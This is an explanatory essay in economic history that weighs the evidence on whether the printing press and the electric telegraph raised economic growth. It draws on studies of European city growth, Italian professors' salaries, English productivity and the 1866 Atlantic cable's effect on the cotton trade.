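If printing helped cities by spreading useful knowledge, books containing such knowledge should have helped more than other books. Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, tested this with library records of 5.5 million books published between 1450 and 1800 in ten countries. He compared each city with itself at different times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as location. Cities grew faster after periods in which they had published more books per person. A city at the 75th percentile of book production among cities that published anything grew about 19% more per century than a city that published nothing.

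The subject was known for only 12% of the books. Among these, books on technology and on business and finance had the strongest links with later growth, followed by medicine and history. Religion and literature had no reliable link. These differences are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that people in prosperous cities bought more books of every kind. But people in a city that was already becoming a financial centre could still have bought more books about finance for that reason.

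Useful books were a small part of what early printers sold. Religious works made up as much as 80% of books in the first decade of printing and again in the 1520s. Science, medicine, technology and agriculture together accounted for about 5% in the fifteenth century. Books on technology became common only after 1750, so their link with growth is weak evidence about the first 150 years of printing.

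Queiró's results also count against the argument about merchants' manuals. When he separated business books from finance books, the whole effect came from finance. Business books, which include accounting and commercial arithmetic, had almost no link with growth, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. His data also leave out Italy, where both the *Treviso Arithmetic* and Pacioli's book were published.

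Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, found by contrast that books of business education had a uniquely strong link with local growth. He used records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. To estimate the link, he relied on changes in printing that followed the deaths of firm owners, because these changes had nothing to do with a city's prospects. When an owner died, the firm produced much less, but other printers moved in, and competition and the city's total output then remained higher.

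*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) shows that the benefit of a press depended partly on whether its owner had a rival. Many cities had only one printer, who faced little outside competition because books were expensive to transport. When another firm opened, local prices fell by 25%. In cities where more printers competed to sell business books, those books became much easier to get, and more local people went on to notable careers in trade and the professions.

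### Large in a city, invisible in a country

The city results and the national figures are compatible, because few Europeans lived in cities with presses. The early printing cities in Dittmar's comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500 and roughly 4.2 million in 1600. If a press made each city 21% larger, about 0.7 million of the inhabitants in 1600 were there because of printing. If it made each 78% larger, about 1.8 million were. That is about 1% to 2% of the around 80 million people living in the countries in the comparison in 1600.

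If each of these people would otherwise have worked on a farm and produced half as much, their moves to the city made total output about 1% to 2% higher by 1600, which added 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. That is several times the direct saving from making books more cheaply, but far too little to see in estimates for any economy of the time. The true figure would be lower if cities mostly took people from one another, and higher if presses also made existing residents more productive or if useful books reached people in other places.

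England is an especially poor place to look for the effect because its early printing cities in this comparison had only about 55,000 inhabitants in 1500. They could have grown very quickly without much effect on Clark's national figures. Dittmar compares the missing national effect with economists' long failure to find the effect of computers in productivity statistics. These sixteenth-century estimates also cannot include benefits that arrived later, such as any contribution printing made to modern science.

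## Whether printing led to the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions

Some historians argue that Gutenberg's press helped lead to the steam engine. In their account, cheap books let scholars compare and correct texts, which made science cumulative, so that each generation could start from what the last had found. Science then led to useful techniques, which led to modern industry. If all this is right, printing helped to start a growth transition, even though it added very little to output in its first 150 years.

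The argument requires all four steps to be true. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

Printing also came long before both revolutions. Many historians date the Scientific Revolution from 1543, when Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy and Vesalius his anatomy. That was about ninety years after the first printed books. The British inventions that usually mark the start of the Industrial Revolution came more than two centuries later, from the 1760s.

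### Comparing and correcting texts

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for printing's effect on science in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added mistakes, so a text tended to get worse with each copy. A printer could correct one edition's mistakes in the next, and readers in different cities could discuss the same table or diagram. A scholar could also afford to own books by several authorities on a subject, and would notice when they disagreed.

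In 1563, for example, Tycho Brahe, a sixteen-year-old Danish student, watched Jupiter pass close to Saturn and checked the date against printed tables. Those that followed Ptolemy's system were wrong by about a month, and newer ones that used Copernicus's work were wrong by several days. Tycho decided that astronomy needed better observations, and he spent much of his life making them.

The historian Adrian Johns criticised Eisenstein's account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that nothing about a press makes a text reliable. Early printers made many errors, changed texts without permission and pirated one another's books, so readers had little reason to trust a text just because it was printed. They came to trust printed books only after authors, booksellers and learned societies had spent generations building reputations and enforcing rules. There is plenty of evidence of printers'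 misconduct. In 1496, for example, a witness told the Venetian authorities that printers stole proofs of a rival's new book from his workmen, then rushed out their own edition before he could finish his.

Johns's criticism is stronger against the idea that printing automatically made texts stable than against the simpler claim that it made more texts available. A scholar could still compare a pirated edition with the original. But a misprint in a table could mislead a thousand readers at once, while a scribe's error misled only the few who used that copy.

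### Professors' pay

If printing made science more valuable, people who knew science should have earned more. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, tested this with 8,357 records of professors' annual salaries at seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. The median professor earned about the same as a skilled building worker before printing, and about twice as much by the second quarter of the sixteenth century. The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed, so the reward for skill had not risen in general.

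Professors of scientific subjects gained most. In the table, pay is in years of a skilled worker's wages.

| Subject taught | Median, 1400–1474 | Median, 1475–1599 | Mean, 1400–1474 | Mean, 1475–1599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, including medicine | 1.23 | 2.46 | 2.07 | 3.90 |
| Law, theology, languages and others | 0.89 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 2.91 |

Dittmar also compared professors at the same university in the same period. In the 25 years after 1475, science professors' pay rose by about 31% relative to their colleagues', with a 95% range of 4% to 66%. There had been no clear trend towards science earlier in the century. The share of teaching in scientific subjects also rose. So did the share of German graduates who went into scientific careers, though that share stayed close to 1%.

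Few of these scholars could have made much money from their books, because other printers pirated them. But a book could make its author famous, and universities and rulers competed to employ famous people. Galileo hurried his telescope discoveries into print in 1610 because he feared someone else would publish first. He then left his chair at Padua to become court mathematician in Florence. In the Italian records, each further publication on science or mathematics was associated with almost double the pay. However, most professors never published anything, and the estimate is imprecise, with a range of 25% to about 200% for the increase.

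The main weakness of this evidence is the lack of a proper comparison group. Rome got a press in 1467, Bologna and Florence in 1471, and Padua in 1472. With so little variation in timing between university cities, the study mostly compares the years before printing with the years after, so anything else that changed in Italy at the time could have caused the rise. Dittmar points out that the rise began before Columbus reached the Americas and before the Reformation, which rules out the two most obvious alternatives.

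Many of the "science" professors taught medicine, which weakens that defence. In the arts faculties, which taught astronomy, mathematics and natural philosophy, professors of scientific and other subjects earned about the same until a large gap opened in the early sixteenth century. So for the subjects that mattered most to Copernicus and Galileo, the timing fits the voyages of discovery about as well as it fits printing. It also fits the Italian wars, which began in 1494 and made rulers want mathematicians who understood artillery and fortification.

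Dittmar finds a similar break in a historical handbook that lists 1,323 important discoveries and inventions made between 1200 and 1650. Their number did not grow before 1450 but grew steadily afterwards. However, printing also helped records survive, so the handbook may omit earlier discoveries whose manuscripts were lost. Salary records do not have this problem, because universities kept them for their own accounts whether or not a professor became famous.

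### From science to useful techniques

A dyer in 1700 who wanted to stop his colours fading would have had to find out whether anyone had a solution and who it was, pay to learn it, and check that it was right. Mokyr (2004), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, calls the total of these expenses the *access cost* of knowledge, and counts the printing press among the inventions that reduced it most. How far it fell depended on what people printed and in which language, since a Latin treatise was of little use to most dyers. By around 1600, about 60% of new scientific books were in everyday languages, up from about 1% in the early years of printing.

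Mokyr also distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. In 1795 Nicolas Appert found that food kept for a long time if he sealed it in a container and heated it, but nobody yet knew that heat killed the microbes that spoiled food. People can invent a technique like this by trial and error, but they struggle to improve it because they do not know which details matter. When they understand more about why it works, they waste less time on ideas that cannot work, and one improvement can lead to another.

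Europe had seen bursts of invention before the Industrial Revolution. The fifteenth century produced several important inventions, including printing, but progress then slowed. In Mokyr's view, the Industrial Revolution was different because invention continued after the first famous machines. If engineers had stopped making improvements in 1800, Britain would have had cheaper cotton, cheaper iron and some steam engines, which would have raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Instead, they went on to make better looms, hotter furnaces and steam engines that could pull trains.

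But scientific discoveries contributed little to early industrialization. Mokyr accepts that few important inventions before or after 1800 came directly from science, and that its influence on industry became decisive only after 1870. In the mid-eighteenth century the Scottish chemist William Cullen promised manufacturers that chemistry would improve their work, and they paid to hear him lecture. Yet in 1790 the best chemists could still do little to explain why fabrics took some dyes and not others.

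Mokyr's claim is therefore mainly about the methods and attitudes that science encouraged. Researchers published their results, tested one another's claims, and increasingly believed that knowledge should improve people's lives. Mokyr calls the practical side of this movement the *Industrial Enlightenment*. Its members wrote manuals, compiled encyclopedias, and founded societies where manufacturers could meet scientists. James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine, knew the chemist Joseph Black well, although historians disagree about whether Watt's main idea owed anything to Black's theory of heat.

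English books show a similar change in attitudes. Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun, Austin Kennedy and Jared Rubin used a computer to analyse the language of 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. From the seventeenth century, writers on science used less and less religious language. Books about industry, especially those that combined science with political economy, used more of the language of progress. Mokyr's account predicts this pattern, but the pattern cannot show that the books changed what anyone did. Authors might have written more about progress because they could see it around them.

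### The readers of the Encyclopédie

The French *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in 1751, was the most famous reference work of the Enlightenment. One of its publishers kept a list of more than 8,000 subscriptions, with the city where each was sold. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) used the list to estimate how many scientifically minded people lived in each of almost 200 French cities.

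Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, when France was industrialising. The link was weaker before 1750. Areas with more subscribers also had taller soldiers after 1820 (height is a rough guide to how well people ate as children) and higher incomes in the mid-nineteenth century. Using a survey of more than 14,000 firms from the 1840s, Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that firms in these areas were more productive in industries where technology was changing quickly, but not in older industries.

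This is good evidence that people with technical knowledge helped industry to grow, but much weaker evidence that printing did. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not think that the *Encyclopédie* created this local expertise, and it did not cover steam engines or cotton-spinning machines. Many of the same places had scientific societies before it appeared, so the subscriptions mostly show where educated, curious people lived.

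Two other results suggest that more reading was not enough to speed up growth. Cities where people bought more books of all kinds did not grow faster, and neither did places where more people could read. The same is true of whole countries. Almost everyone in Scandinavia could read by 1800, yet Scandinavia fell behind Britain, where education was poor. If printing helped industry, it probably did so through a small number of expert readers.

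### Objections to the Enlightenment account

Clark (2012) argues in *Review Essay* that Mokyr's evidence does not establish a cause. The number of British books on science, medicine and technology rose by 285% during the eighteenth century, but the number of literary works rose by 255%, so Clark suggests that the same reasoning could credit the novel with the Industrial Revolution. The Enlightenment also reached places that did not industrialise. Northern Italy had the electrical pioneers Volta and Galvani, yet its output per person fell slightly between 1760 and 1855.

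Clark's best evidence comes from textiles, which he credits with at least half of England's productivity growth in this period. The leading textile inventors, as the economic historian Robert Allen also points out, were mostly craftsmen with little formal education and few or no links to Enlightenment science. Science could still have influenced them indirectly, because a craftsman can learn a principle from a colleague who read it in a book. But nobody has shown that this happened often enough to explain the new machines.

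Allen's own explanation is that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Clark rejects this too. Coal was already cheap in the Middle Ages, when a building craftsman could buy a ton with less than six days' wages. Allen also argues that the spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, was profitable in England but not in France. To get this result, he has to assume that a jenny with 24 spindles produced only three times as much as a spinning wheel with one.

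Even if Allen is right, printing could have played a part earlier, by contributing to economic growth in the seventeenth century. Allen uses that growth to explain the high British wages of the eighteenth century, on which his theory depends.

### When English productivity began to grow

Nobody measured output in medieval England, but there are good records of wages and reasonable estimates of population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used these to estimate total factor productivity from 1250 to 1870. In a Malthusian economy, wages fall as population rises. In their simplest version, the relationship is:

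$$w = \text{constant} + a - \alpha l$$

Here $w$, $a$ and $l$ are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly wages respond to population. The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate $\alpha$, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.70. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should then rise by about 62%. If they rise by 80% instead, productivity must have grown by about 11%.

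Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict. The table gives the estimates from the main version of the model, which also includes capital and lets land become less important after 1760.

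| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% |

The last figure depends heavily on how the model treats land. Steam engines let people get energy from coal instead of from forests and pasture, so a shortage of land held back production less. If the model leaves out this change, productivity growth after 1800 comes out at 16% a decade. Much of what people call the Industrial Revolution therefore came from easing the limits that land placed on production.

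The date when growth began is uncertain. The most likely year is 1600, but the simple version of the model gives a 41% chance that growth began in 1640 or later. Clark's series instead implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in income per person from 1270, almost two centuries before Gutenberg.

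Bouscasse and colleagues name printing, and the rise in literacy that came with it, as a plausible cause of the growth after 1600. They also name the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers and the expansion of foreign trade. Their method can show when productivity changed but cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### A lag of 150 to 350 years

If these dates are right, English productivity began to grow about 150 years after Gutenberg set up his press, and its growth sped up again about 350 years after the press. Clark thinks the 100 to 130 years between the start of the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution are too long for the Enlightenment to have caused it. By that standard, printing came too early to have caused either increase in growth.

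Clark's rule is too strict. A cause can take centuries to have its full effect if it works through a series of events that each follow fairly soon after the last. Tycho used tables based on Copernicus, Kepler used Tycho's observations, and Newton used Kepler's laws. These steps took about 140 years, and historians can document each one. The later steps in the argument from printing to industry are much harder to trace, and historians have no similar record connecting Newton to the spinning jenny.

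A long lag also leaves time for many other things to happen. Between 1450 and 1800, Europeans colonised the Americas, went through the Reformation, set up banks and stock markets, and began to burn coal on a huge scale in England. Any of these could have caused later growth or been necessary for it. The theory is hard to refute because it sets no length for the lag. If English productivity had begun to grow in 1500 or 1750, people could have credited printing just as easily.

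### When there was little worth printing

One explanation for the delay is that a better way to spread ideas is not worth much until there are plenty of good ideas to spread. Suppose each new technique is worth 1 crown a year to every workshop that learns it, and printing lets it reach 50 more workshops. Printing then adds 100 crowns a year to the value of each year's inventions if people invent two techniques a year, and 10,000 crowns if they invent 200.

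Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022) argue in *Technology of Cultural Transmission I* that communication and new ideas are *complements*, meaning that each is more valuable when the other is present. Readers want technical books only if there is something new to put in them, and people have more reason to make discoveries if many others will read about them. In the worst case, discoveries and demand for technical books both stay low, because hardly anyone wants the books when there are few discoveries to read about, and this leaves little reward for making more.

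Much of early printers' trade was in religious books. Hugh-Jones and Tvede suggest that these books also had economic value because they taught people to work hard, save money and keep their word, which helped them do business with strangers. They offer a theory with historical examples, but do not measure whether readers of religious books became more honest or more productive.

Complementarity fits the late growth in productivity and the secrecy of the skilled trades, which left printers with little craft knowledge to publish. It fits less well with the evidence on professors, whose pay began to rise within a few decades of the first Italian presses. Science seems to have responded to printing quite quickly, and most of the delay came between scientific advances and their use in production.

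If the argument is right, we can't say what share of later growth printing caused, because most of the gain needed both the press and the 200 techniques. The press brought the techniques to far more workshops than they would otherwise have reached, but it would have had little to spread without them.

### China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire

Other countries' experience of printing is a partial test of whether it led to the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century. Under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279), printing became common, and the government printed handbooks on farming and medicine as well as the Confucian classics. In the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. It did not replace wooden blocks, partly because written Chinese uses thousands of characters. Blocks also had the advantage that a printer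 could store them for years and print a few copies whenever someone wanted them.

China had cheap books and scholars who compared and corrected texts with great skill, but it had neither a scientific revolution like Europe's nor an industrial one. The Italian missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived there from 1582 to 1610, was struck by how many books there were and how little they cost. In the seventeenth century the scholar Yan Ruoqu showed that parts of the *Book of Documents*, one of the most revered classics, were later forgeries.

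Bouscasse and colleagues mention Song China, along with ancient Greece and the Dutch golden age, among several historical periods of sustained growth that eventually faded. Printing may have contributed to Song China's prosperity, but it did not sustain it.

Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, the date of the oldest surviving book printed with it, and the royal government set up a type foundry in 1403. But the government controlled most printing and usually produced no more than a few hundred copies of a book, mainly for officials and scholars. There was little commercial book trade. King Sejong introduced a simple alphabet in the 1440s, but scholars went on writing in Chinese. Korea is not a good test of the effects of cheap books, because metal type did not make books cheap there.

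In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew by the early sixteenth century, but no press in Istanbul printed books in Turkish until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in the 1720s. There is little evidence for the bans by two sultans that historians used to blame. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that the sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and that printing would have weakened those scholars. Demand may also have been low. Müteferrika published only seventeen works, and many copies were still unsold when he died. The Ottoman case is consistent with both the idea that industry needed printing and the idea that something else held back both.

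China is the most useful of these comparisons, and it suggests that cheap books were not enough to produce a scientific or industrial revolution. Mokyr thinks China lacked the Enlightenment belief that people could control nature by understanding it. China and Europe also differed in who paid for science. Europe had many rulers and universities that competed for talented people, while China had one government, whose examinations rewarded knowledge of the classics. Dittmar finds that before 1450, European cities with a university or a royal court were no more likely than others to have an active scientist. After 1450, a university raised the chance by about 18 percentage points and a court by about 15. This is what we would expect if printing helped science mainly where someone was willing to employ scientists.

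Europe itself provides one more reason for doubt. Germany and Italy took up printing faster than England did, yet England industrialised first.

### How strong each step is

Modern science probably needed printing, among other things, and science probably helped sustain industrial growth after 1800. Nobody has shown that printing was the decisive factor in either.

| Step | Verdict | Main reason for doubt |
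|---|---|---|
| Cheap books helped scholars compare and correct texts | Well supported | Early printers also spread errors, and nobody has measured the net effect |
| Comparison and correction made science cumulative | Plausible | Italian university cities got presses at almost the same time, and similar scholarship in China had no such result |
| Science led to useful techniques | Plausible for its methods and open publication, weak for its discoveries before about 1870 | The main textile inventors had little contact with science |
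| Useful techniques led to industry | Well supported | Cheap coal may explain why some of them paid |
| Printing led to industry | Untested as a whole | The lag is very long, and there are too few independent cases to compare |

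## The electric telegraph

The telegraph let people send news faster than anyone could carry it. Economists can study its effects more closely than those of printing because the telegraph's effects began within days and newspapers printed prices every day. The first lines opened in Britain in 1837 and in the United States in 1844, according to Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Telegraph* (2026). The telegraph remained the main way to send urgent messages over long distances until after 1900.

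The electric telegraph had one serious predecessor. By 1799 France had a network of towers on which operators moved mechanical arms to signal entries in a codebook. But the towers needed daylight and clear weather and could not handle many messages.

### Speeds and prices

Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* gives travel times from New York to Chicago of about six weeks in 1800, three weeks in 1830 and two days in 1860. Better transport had therefore removed 95% of the delay on this route by 1860. The telegraph cut the other two days to almost nothing. It saved more time across the Atlantic, where a steamship took around ten days.

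A ten-word telegram from New York to Chicago cost $1.55 in 1850, $1.00 in 1870 and 40 cents in 1890. Messages by the Atlantic cable were far more expensive. When the cable opened in 1866, the minimum charge was £20 for 20 words, several months' pay for a labourer. By 1888 a word cost a shilling, a twentieth of the original price.

The telegraph companies' own productivity grew quickly. American figures in Hopkins and Bond, in *Scientific American Reference Book*, show that the cost of handling an average message fell from 63 cents in 1868 to 23 cents in 1888, or about 5% a year. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, explains that if wages and other input prices stay the same, productivity grows as fast as costs fall. Telegraph receipts in 1888 were $19.7 million, about 0.14% of a national income of roughly $14 billion. The direct contribution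 to American productivity growth was therefore tiny:

$$5\% \times 0.0014 \approx 0.007\% \text{ a year}$$

That is about twice the highest figure for English printing.

This calculation covers only the cost of sending messages, not what speed was worth to customers. Economists often value a new technology by its *social saving*, the extra amount people would have paid for the same service from the next best alternative. That works badly for the telegraph because the alternative was a letter. In 1868 a letter cost 3 cents and the average telegram cost more than a dollar, and people paid the difference to save time.

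Crafts cites a rule of thumb from the economist Jerry Hausman for estimating how much customers gain from a new service of this kind, beyond what they pay for it. The gain is roughly half the industry's revenue divided by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity was one, American customers gained about $10 million in 1888, or less than 0.1% of national income. If it was only a quarter, they gained 0.3%. The higher elasticity is more plausible, because the number of messages rose eightfold in the twenty years when the average charge fell by 70%, though the country's growth explains part of the rise.

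Even this misses some of the benefit, because one telegram could inform a whole market. The cotton exchanges in New York and Liverpool had newsrooms where merchants could read telegraphed prices without paying for them.

### Buying cotton on old news

Cotton was the most important good in world trade in the mid-nineteenth century, making up more than half of American exports and a third of British imports. Merchants bought it at the New York exchange, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it to mill owners. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) used this trade to measure the value of faster news.

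A merchant shipping cotton from New York had to guess what it would sell for when it reached Liverpool about ten days later. Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, his latest news from Liverpool was also about ten days old, so he had to predict the price about twenty days after the last one he knew. The cable cut that gap to about eleven days, because the news was then only about a day old.

A New York merchant's guess about the Liverpool price could be badly wrong. On 30 September 1865, demand from the mills rose, and people in Liverpool learned that Lancashire had less cotton in stock than they had believed. The price jumped from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. But the ship that reached New York on 2 October brought prices from 23 September. Merchants there didn't hear about the shortage until 9 October. The New York price then rose at once, and they shipped an unusually large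 quantity of cotton, which could not have reached Liverpool until about 19 October. With a working cable, they could have sent it a week earlier.

When demand fell, merchants made the opposite mistake. They kept buying at prices that were now too high, and the cotton arrived when mills did not want it. Liverpool's warehouses could absorb some of these errors, but storage was expensive and could not make up for cotton that had never been shipped.

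### The cable of 1866

Engineers tried for almost ten years to lay a lasting cable across the Atlantic. One cable snapped in 1857, another worked for three weeks in 1858, and a third broke in 1865. Few people expected the next attempt to succeed, but it did, on 28 July 1866. The timing depended on luck and the weather, not on the cotton market, and merchants could not have prepared for it, so the cable makes a good natural experiment.

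Steinwender collected daily figures from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for the year before the cable and the year after. They cover 604 working days and include prices for the same grade of cotton in New York and Liverpool, shipments, freight charges and the date of the latest news from across the ocean.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of latest news, working days | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
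| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence a pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of that gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Bales shipped from New York to Liverpool per working day | 460 | 632 | +37% |

Before the cable, news had taken between 7 and 15 days, depending on the weather. Afterwards it usually took one.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before the first of these two years, so the cotton market might have been settling down even without the cable. Steinwender therefore looked at smaller changes in the speed of news. Storms delayed some ships before the cable opened, and faults interrupted the cable for a few days at a time afterwards. Over the two years together, each extra day of delay was associated with about 23% more variance in the price gap. When she allowed for the overall difference between the two years, the figure was 15%, with a 95% interval from just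 below zero to more than 30%, so this check is suggestive but inconclusive by itself.

A better test compares prices that New York merchants knew with prices they could not have known. Before the cable, when the latest ship brought news of a 1% higher Liverpool price, the New York price rose by about 0.4%. The previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York had heard, had no effect. After the cable, the previous day's price had a large effect and the ten-day-old price had almost none. Before the cable, shipments also responded to the known price but not to the unknown one. Recovery from a war would not by itself produce this pattern.

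The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Steinwender's basic model of the trade, faster news reduces the variance of the price gap by a third to a half and raises exports by at most 4%, but the actual changes were much larger. She can match the rise in exports by assuming that merchants had demanded extra profit for the risk of acting on old news, but this does not explain the rest of the fall in variance. She warns that the model is too simple for precise predictions, but something besides the cable may have made the second year calmer.

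### Why steadier prices were worth most

When cotton costs more in Liverpool than in New York, even after transport costs, merchants have shipped too little. Steinwender estimates the loss on a given day as at least:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{g^2}{2(b_D + b_S)}$$

Here $g$ is the price gap after transport costs, $b_D$ is how much an extra unit of cotton lowers the Liverpool price, and $b_S$ is how much it raises the New York price.

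Suppose the gap is 2 pence a pound. On Steinwender's estimates, shipping an extra thousand bales a day would raise the New York price by about 1.8 pence and lower the Liverpool price by about 0.05 pence, so closing the gap would take around 1,080 more bales. The first bale would be worth 2 pence a pound more in Liverpool than in New York and the last would be worth the same in both, for an average difference of 1 penny. At 400 pounds a bale, the loss from not shipping them is about £1,800 that day. A gap of 4 pence would cause four times the loss, because twice as many bales would go unshipped and the average difference in their value would be twice as large.

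Large gaps therefore do disproportionate harm. A gap that is always 1 penny causes half the loss of one that alternates daily between zero and 2 pence, although the average gap is the same. This is why about three quarters of the cable's benefit came from steadier prices and a quarter from a smaller average gap.

On cotton shipped from New York, the annual loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000. The gain of £728,000 was worth about 8% of the value of the exports, with a 95% range of 4% to 13%. Prices converged as much as if the two countries had abolished a 7% tariff. The American tariffs that ended with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1994 averaged 3%. The range reflects uncertainty about how strongly prices responded to shipments but does not account for other changes between the two years. But the estimate omits benefits that took longer to arrive. In the five years after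 the cable, for example, Liverpool held proportionately about half as much cotton in stock as before the war.

### From cotton to national income

A gain of 8% sounds large, but it applies only to cotton exports. These were worth about $192 million in 1860, or 4.4% of American national income. In 1867 they were worth about $200 million, but wartime inflation had raised national income in dollars, and their share was nearer 2.4%. If every cotton port gained as much as New York, the benefit was:

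$$8\% \times 4.4\% \approx 0.35\% \text{ of income at the 1860 share}$$

$$8\% \times 2.4\% \approx 0.2\% \text{ of income at the 1867 share}$$

Americans must have received less than this, because British mills and their customers shared the gain. Total American output was growing by about 4% a year, so even the full amount equals only about a month of ordinary growth. It was a one-time rise in the level of output, which engineers could not repeat because they had already removed nearly nine of the ten days of delay.

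Britain depended more on trade, so it is a more favourable case for the telegraph. British imports in the 1860s equalled roughly 30% of national income. If cables had saved 8% on all of them, and foreigners had received none of the benefit, British income would have risen by 2.4%. Spread over the roughly two decades that cables took to reach India, Australia and South America, that gain would have added 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. The true figure was probably much smaller, because many imports came from nearby European countries where letters had never taken ten days.

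### Securities, wheat and ships

The Atlantic cable also narrowed transatlantic differences in the prices of bonds and other securities. Steinwender cites work by Kenneth Garbade and William Silber, and later by Christopher Hoag, that found this effect. The effect is weaker evidence of a gain in output. If a London trader hears first that a bond has risen in New York, he can buy it cheaply from someone who has not heard, and his profit is the seller's loss.

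Nonnenmacher makes the same point about grain. Buffalo grain prices lagged New York's by four days until the telegraph linked the two cities in 1848, after which the prices moved together. A Buffalo dealer who got the news before his rivals could profit from it, but that advantage disappears when everyone gets the news at once. Faster news adds to output only if it leads people to do something more useful, such as sending cotton where mills are short of it. More reliable markets may also have encouraged investment, though Nonnenmacher thinks this effect is hard to measure.

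Mette Ejrnæs and Karl Gunnar Persson found that changes in wheat prices spread faster between markets after the transatlantic telegraph opened. But their weekly price data have a 15-year gap around the opening, so they cannot separate the telegraph's effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

Byron Lew and Bruce Cater argue that the telegraph also lowered transport costs and increased trade by keeping ships fuller, although their data begin only in 1870. Tramp steamers had no fixed routes and went wherever they could find cargo. Without the telegraph, a captain might sail to a port where nothing was waiting. The telegraph let the owner find a cargo first and wire instructions to the captain at his next stop. If ships that had been full for 60% of their distance were now full for 75%, the same fleet could carry a quarter more goods.

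### Railways with one track

In *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management*, Alexander Field (1992) thought it unclear how much faster price news contributed to growth. He was more confident that the telegraph helped firms save capital. Steinwender has since measured the gain from faster price news for one good, but the capital savings may have been just as large.

Most early American railways had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions could pass only at sidings. The timetable fixed where they met. If one was late, the other had to wait, because its crew did not know where the late train was. In 1851, railways began to use the telegraph to follow their trains, so a dispatcher could order the waiting train to go on to the next siding. The same track could then safely carry more traffic.

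The alternative was to lay a second track. Nonnenmacher reports an estimate that doing this across the whole American network would have cost $957 million in 1893, when the capital of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, was $123 million. If investors wanted a return of 6%, the extra track would have cost about $57 million a year, or 0.4% of national income. That figure is probably too high, since railways would not have laid a second track on quiet lines, but it leaves out similar savings elsewhere. In *Communications*, Field describes this as a general pattern in which businesses use communications to get more work out of their existing buildings and equipment.

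### What fits in a telegram

The telegraph could have had a larger effect if it had helped new techniques to spread, but telegrams suited short, standard messages, and few techniques could be explained in one. At a shilling a word, sending a 50,000-word engineering manual across the Atlantic would have cost £2,500, whereas a ship could carry the book for a few pence.

Réka Juhász and Claudia Steinwender found a similar limit in trade. When a country joined the telegraph network, its trade in cotton yarn grew more than its trade in finished cloth. A buyer could order yarn by a number indicating its fineness, but he needed to see a sample of a printed pattern. They also found that the telegraph helped spread cotton production technology, partly by making machinery easier to trade.

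Written instructions seem to have mattered more than the telegraph for industry as a whole. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that countries moved into the industries that could benefit from new techniques only where people had access to written technical knowledge. Japan did so only after its government put a vast amount of this knowledge into writing in the late nineteenth century. Books and manuals could spread such knowledge without a telegraph, though a telegram could still help someone find an engineer or order a missing part.

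The people who built the telegraph learned how to make batteries, wires, insulation and electrical instruments. Thomson's *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?* examines the 5,300 patents that 250 American telegraph inventors received between 1836 and 1929, and argues that their knowledge was essential to later electrical inventions. If so, some of the gains from electric light and motors should be credited to the telegraph, even though those gains came decades later and in other industries. But university science also contributed, and nobody knows how long electrification would have taken without telegraph engineers.

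### Growth in the age of railways and steam

The historical estimates of Angus Maddison, an economist who reconstructed national incomes over several centuries, give these approximate annual growth rates:

| | 1840 to 1870 | 1870 to 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, total output | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Britain, output per person | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| United States, total output | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| United States, output per person | 1.4% | 1.8% |

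Total output grew slightly more slowly in both Britain and the United States after 1870, as telegraph cables spread around the world. Growth in output per person sped up in the United States but slowed in Britain, although Britain was at the centre of the cable network. The telegraph may still have helped, since growth might have slowed further without it, but these figures rule out a change in growth comparable to the one that came with industry.

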